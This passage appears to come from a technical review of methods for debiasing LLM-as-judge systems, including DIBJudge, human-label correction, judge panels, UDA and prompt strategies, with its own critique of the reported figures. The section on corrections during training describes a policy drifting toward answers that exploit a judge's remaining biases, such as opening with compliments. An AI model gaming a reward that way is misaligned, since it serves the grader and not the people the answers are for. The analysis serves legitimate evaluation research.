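The penalty is zero when μ is 0 and σ is 1, in which case the number is noise unrelated to the text. When μ is 2 and σ is 0.5, the penalty is about 2.3. Training therefore favors keeping only information that improves the verdict enough to offset the penalty it adds.

The capture term trains Z_b on two tasks related to translationese. The first is to predict which of several ranges the text's probability under a language model falls into. The second is to align with the representations of back-translated text. Designing these tasks requires knowing the artifact in advance.

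Separation penalizes overlap between the two representations by adding up the squared covariances between every number in Z_r and every number in Z_b. This adds just 18% to training time, but it detects only linear relationships. If a number in Z_r is −1, 0 or 1 equally often and a number in Z_b is its square, their covariance is zero, even though the first completely determines the second. A more thorough measure of dependence gave almost the same bias severity (0.138 instead of 0.142) and made training take 2.8 times as long as usual.

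#### What DIBJudge achieved

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, DIBJudge lowered bias severity on translated text by 66%, from 0.247 to 0.083. Zhang and colleagues also tested two biases that the capture tasks did not cover. The correlation between an answer's length and its rating fell by 43%, from 0.553 to 0.314, and the severity of self-preference fell by 30%, from 0.314 to 0.219.

It's unclear how much of the two smaller changes is an improvement. Longer answers may deserve somewhat higher ratings, so the right correlation isn't necessarily zero. A self-preference severity of 0.314 means the judge's own answers already lost most of the consistent comparisons, and we can't tell without a gold judgment whether they should have lost more.

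The correction did not make DIBJudge less accurate. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge picked the better answer. All three judges start from the same 8-billion-parameter model, and the last two were trained on the same grading data.

| Judge | m-RewardBench (23 languages) | RewardBench (English) | MM-Eval (18 languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 86.1 | 88.8 | 82.2 |
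| mR3, ordinary fine-tuning | 88.6 | 90.1 | 85.3 |
| DIBJudge | 91.4 | 91.0 | 87.5 |

Removing more information can reduce accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their compression with a cruder kind that maps each representation to one of a fixed set of codes, severity fell slightly, from 0.091 to 0.082, but accuracy on m-RewardBench dropped from 89.3% to 84.9%.

The results by language are less even. The next table covers only the pairs in which the machine version also contains an added mistake. Each cell gives the severity after ordinary fine-tuning, followed by the severity for DIBJudge.

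| Dataset | High-resource languages | Mid-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya | 0.103 → 0.043 | 0.138 → 0.055 | 0.266 → 0.164 |
| Belebele | 0.074 → 0.012 | 0.085 → 0.013 | 0.117 → 0.097 |
| XL-Sum | 0.086 → 0.022 | 0.123 → 0.012 | 0.168 → 0.069 |

The improvement was proportionally weakest in low-resource languages on all three datasets, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as strongest there. On Belebele, severity fell by 84% in high-resource languages but only 17% in low-resource ones, where the problem was worst to begin with.

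#### Why the severity figures differ

The paper gives several different severities for the full method:

| Comparison | Severity without the component or method | Severity of the full method |
|---|---|---|
| DIBJudge against ordinary fine-tuning | 0.247 | 0.083 |
| With and without the two capture tasks | 0.421 | 0.147 |
| With and without the capture term | 0.039 | 0.031 |
| With and without separation, on Llama 3 8B | 0.284 | 0.142 |

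A different base model may explain the last row. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the other differences. The experiments in the second and third rows both remove whatever teaches Z_b to recognize translationese, so they should produce nearly the same weakened judge, yet one has a severity of 0.421 and the other 0.039. The full judges in these two rows have almost the same accuracy, 89.2% and 89.9%, so one is unlikely to be a much better model. The gap most likely arises because the experiments used different test pairs, with different languages, datasets or kinds of mistake. Figures are therefore comparable only within a row, and a severity of 0.031 in one row and 0.247 in another don't show a reduction of nearly 90%.

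The third row also raises a doubt about how the method works. Without the capture term, Z_b isn't trained to absorb anything in particular, so separating the verdict from it shouldn't specifically remove translationese. Yet the judge did almost as well on those pairs. The second row suggests the opposite, that capture is essential.

The judge's severity of 0.083 is also hard to reconcile with a test for leftover information, in which a simple classifier told human from machine-translated text with 96.1% accuracy from Z_b but only 50.3% from Z_r, which is no better than guessing. If Z_r contains no trace of a text's origin, a judge that reads only Z_r should have a severity near 0.5 when the two versions are equally good. The judge must be using either other differences between the texts, such as added mistakes or meaning lost in back-translation, or traces of origin that a simple classifier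 can't detect.

If the pairs behind this result contained mistakes, better detection of them could explain the whole result. Under the earlier formula, which assumes that a judge guesses whenever it misses the mistake, severity falls from 0.247 to 0.083 when the judge spots 72% of mistakes instead of 34%. That improvement would be valuable, but it would not show that the judge's preference for translated wording had been corrected.

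#### Back-translation and natural translationese

By default, DIBJudge is trained and tested on back-translations from the same system, NLLB, so it could learn to recognize NLLB's output while learning little about translationese in general. Zhang and colleagues checked this by training with back-translations from six other systems, including GPT-4o and Google Translate. Severity stayed between 0.14 and 0.18, compared with 0.15 for NLLB, so the correction doesn't seem to depend on patterns specific to one system.

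All seven systems produced their text by back-translation, but natural translationese comes from literal translators or from models that write German with English habits. Many of the "human" texts in the test are themselves translations, so a judge can succeed without preferring native writing.

MM-Eval relies more on material from native speakers, so the gain there is some evidence that the training did not make the judge worse at judging native text. But MM-Eval mostly tests reasoning, safety and knowledge of a language, and its pairs don't isolate translated wording. The Swedish subtitles that Kunz and colleagues collected would be a better test, since an annotator wrote an idiomatic alternative to each literal line. The idiom triplets would also work. If DIBJudge chose the idiomatic versions more often than an ordinary judge trained on the same data, that would show that its correction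 extends beyond back-translation.

### When human judgments are available

Human judgments can correct a judge without anyone identifying the artifact that biases it. Suppose a judge prefers model A to model B in 60% of 50,000 pairs of responses, and readers then label 500 of those pairs. In that sample, the judge prefers A in 62% of pairs and the readers prefer A in 55%. The judge overrates A by 7 points, so the corrected win rate is 53%.

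The correction is more precise when the judge agrees with readers more often. If they disagree on 25% of the sample, the typical error of the corrected figure is about 2.2 points, which is no better than using the 500 human labels alone. If they disagree on 10%, the error falls to about 1.4 points. Giving the judge less weight in the estimate would help, but the gain is limited. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no debiasing method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This limit will often apply to developers testing their newest model.

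This kind of correction also applies to an average. It can correct a model's win rate, but it doesn't identify which of the other 49,500 verdicts were wrong, and a policy learns from individual verdicts.

### Panels of judges

A panel of judges needs no human labels. The judges vote, in the hope that the majority will outvote each judge's errors. Kohli tested how independent those errors are with nine judges from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs that 100 people had also labelled, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

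The result is an effective number of votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is worth 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached a correct majority about 94% of the time. The real panel did so 72.0% of the time, while its best member alone scored 71.8%. On two similar tasks, the best single judge beat the panel, 84.2% to 77.7% and 91.2% to 88.7%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even when they used the correct answers. Kohli also found an effective number of 2.0 on a set of ordinary answer comparisons, so the problem isn't limited to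 logic questions.

But finding the best judge requires correct answers, and the best model changed from Qwen3-32B on the first task to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. Kohli points to earlier work in which panels beat the average single judge. A small panel is therefore a reasonable way for a developer with no human labels to reduce the risk of choosing a bad judge, and most of the benefit comes from the first five members.

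Panels should work better against family preference, because each judge favours a different family. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the make-up of a panel balanced across four families changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes. In a balanced panel, a Llama judge's extra support for Llama offsets a Qwen judge's extra support for Qwen when the two families' answers are compared. *CoEval* (2026), a system for ranking models on custom tasks, uses panels from different families for this reason.

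The cancellation works only for families that have a judge on the panel. If each judge adds about 5 points for its own family, as in that experiment, a Llama answer still gains a little over one point on average from a panel of four when it is compared with an answer from an outside family. A panel also can't cancel a preference that its members share. Four of the five judges tested in *Judging the Judges* chose markdown much more often than people did, so a vote among them would too.

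### Training judges to agree

*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement among judges as a training target. Its method, "unsupervised debiasing alignment", needs no human labels. Ten models answered 500 prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark and then judged one another's answers in pairs, producing 450,000 verdicts.

Each judge's verdicts feed into a separate set of Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. After every comparison, a model's rating changes by this rule:

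new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the expected result depends on the two models' current ratings. With the usual K of 32, a model that beats an equally rated rival gains 32 × (1 − 0.5), or 16 points.

UDA replaces K and the result with values from a small neural network. The network's inputs measure how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer to the same prompt. If the winner closely resembles the judge's own answer, the network might lower K to 10 and the result to 0.6, and the winner would gain only one point. Training adjusts the network so that every judge's ratings move towards the average of the ten judges' ordinary ratings.

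Before this correction, self-preference on Arena-Hard varied widely. GPT-4o rated its own answers 38% lower than the other judges did on average, and GLM-4-Flash rated its own 90% higher. The zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary, so the direction of these differences means more than their size. On 100 new prompts, self-preference ranged from −21% to +56% before the correction and from −15% to +4% after it.

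People also judged the answers to the new prompts. UDA raised the average correlation between a judge's ratings and the human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81. However, the plain average of the ten judges' uncorrected ratings had a correlation of 0.89. These correlations are based on only ten models, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.89 may not mean much, but there is no sign that UDA beats simple averaging. Its practical advantage is that, once the network is trained, a developer can correct one judge without running the other nine.

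#### When agreement is misleading

*UDA* includes a theorem that moving judges towards their average can't increase their total bias. In simplified form, each judge's new bias is a mix of its old bias and the average bias. Suppose three judges have biases of 60, −40 and 10 points when rating a model. The average is 10, and moving each judge halfway there leaves biases of 35, −15 and 10. The total, ignoring signs, falls from 110 to 60.

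Now suppose all three judges favor padded answers, so their scores for a model that pads are 70, 50 and 30 points too high. Moving each score halfway to the average, which is 50 points too high, changes the errors to 60, 50 and 40. The judges now disagree half as much, but the total bias is still 150. The theorem allows this because it rules out only an increase in total bias. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method could reinforce a bias that most judges share.

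Judges can agree more with each other while becoming less accurate. Removing the features based on the judge's own answer made the judges agree slightly more than under the full method, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51, below the 0.65 of the uncorrected ratings.

UDA can also pull a judge that disagrees with the others for good reason toward the consensus. On the new prompts, it raised the correlation between Claude 3.5's ratings and the consensus from −0.22 to 0.18. Without human labels, UDA cannot distinguish an unusually biased judge from one that detects a fault the others miss. It is best suited to correcting preferences that vary from judge to judge, such as self-preference. If judges acquired a preference for translated wording from similar training data, UDA would leave it in place.

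### Better instructions for one judge

*Judging the Judges* compared remedies that change only the prompt or the number of calls. The position swap runs each comparison with the answers in both orders and counts contradictory verdicts as a tie. The reasoning prompt requires a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. The combined strategy adds a scoring rubric to the reasoning prompt and runs each comparison in both orders.

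The table shows how much each strategy changed the judge's accuracy, in percentage points. On MT-Bench, accuracy means agreement with human verdicts on 400 pairs. On LLMBar, it means choosing the better answer in about 200 pairs where the worse one is superficially appealing.

| Judge | MT-Bench: swap | MT-Bench: reasoning | MT-Bench: combined | LLMBar: swap | LLMBar: reasoning | LLMBar: combined |
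|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.8 | +7.2 | +11.5 | −4.0 | +13.0 | +4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.7 | +2.0 | +7.5 | −1.5 | +3.0 | +1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0 | +1.0 | +4.5 | −6.5 | +4.0 | −13.0 |
| GPT-4o | +1.5 | +0.4 | +0.7 | −11.1 | +3.0 | −8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.7 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −7.5 | 0.0 | −7.0 |

Reasoning never lowered accuracy, but it produced large gains only for Claude. The best result on MT-Bench was 71.0%, from Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined strategy, at about a tenth of a cent per comparison. Claude reached 69.5% with the same strategy at about 15 times the price. The 1.5-point difference could easily be due to chance, so the cheaper judge was at least as good a choice.

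Ties explain much of the contrast between the two benchmarks. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, while four of the five judges called only 3% or 4% ties. The position swap produces more ties, some of which match the human ones. LLMBar has a correct answer for every pair, so every tie there counts as a mistake.

Judges could agree more with people without becoming less biased. Reasoning reduced the preference for markdown, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude, on a scale where 1 means always choosing markdown. But the combined strategy raised Claude's preference above its uncorrected level, to 0.73. It also moved four of the five judges towards longer answers. GPT-4o went from no clear preference (−0.04) to +0.28, and Claude from −0.12 to +0.14. The more elaborate prompt may have led these judges to reward apparent thoroughness more.

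#### Checklists

A checklist specifies what the judge should reward, so nobody has to list every artifact it should ignore. *Judging the Judges* uses a rubric that is a loose example, in which the judge scores accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning from 1 to 5 before choosing a winner. On its own, the rubric changed agreement on MT-Bench by −1.0 to +2.2 points. On LLMBar, it lowered Llama's accuracy by 8 points and made little difference to the other judges.

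This is a weak test of checklists. Padding can look like completeness, and headings can look like clarity. The judge was also free to choose a winner that its own scores didn't support. A stricter checklist would list the facts a good answer must contain, have the judge mark each one as present or absent, and calculate the verdict from the marks. Style would then matter only if it affected whether the judge found a fact. *CoEval* saves work by generating a rubric automatically from a description of the task, but the rubric can still reward vague qualities.

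Checklists are most promising where an expert can supply the content. For Zamaraeva and colleagues, for example, approved translations helped an AI judge grade film jokes. Such a checklist relies on human judgment, but people have to make that judgment only once for each question. Checklists are less useful for judging naturalness, because no list of facts determines whether a sentence sounds like native German.

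### Corrections during training

The experiments with DIBJudge, UDA, panels, rewriting and prompts all used fixed sets of answers, none of which came from a policy trained on the corrected judge's rewards. This is a much easier test than using the judge in training, where the policy keeps moving towards any preference the correction didn't remove.

Suppose a correction cuts a judge's bonus for opening with a compliment by two-thirds, from 0.2 points to about 0.07, and the starting model compliments the question in 10% of its answers. If the penalty β for moving away from the starting model is 0.1, the ideal policy does so in about 18% of its answers with the correction, compared with 45% without it. If β is 0.02, the remaining bonus still raises the share to nearly 80%. A correction that looks good on a test set may therefore only delay the problem.

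Training a policy against a corrected judge also moves the policy's answers away from the texts used to correct the judge. DIBJudge learned to ignore the differences between human answers and back-translations, but a policy could drift into unnatural wording that back-translation never produces. The network in UDA has the same problem because it learned from the answers of ten particular models.

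The position swap may be more useful in training than its LLMBar results suggest. When a judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers, the result is a tie, which doesn't push the policy toward either answer. Losing some correct verdicts slows learning, but it does less harm than rewarding an answer because it came first.

The closest thing to a test of correction during training comes from translation. *Mending the Holes* and TranslateGemma both used rewards that included a correction, but neither result isolates the correction's effect. That would require a comparison with an otherwise identical policy trained on the uncorrected reward.

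DIBJudge would fit easily into the experiment proposed for judges trained on native and translated German. One set of policies would be trained against DIBJudge and another against the ordinary judge fine-tuned on the same data. If DIBJudge mainly detects more mistakes, the policies trained against it should be more accurate than the others but sound just as translated. If it no longer rewards translated wording, they should also sound more native, and that difference should grow as training continues.
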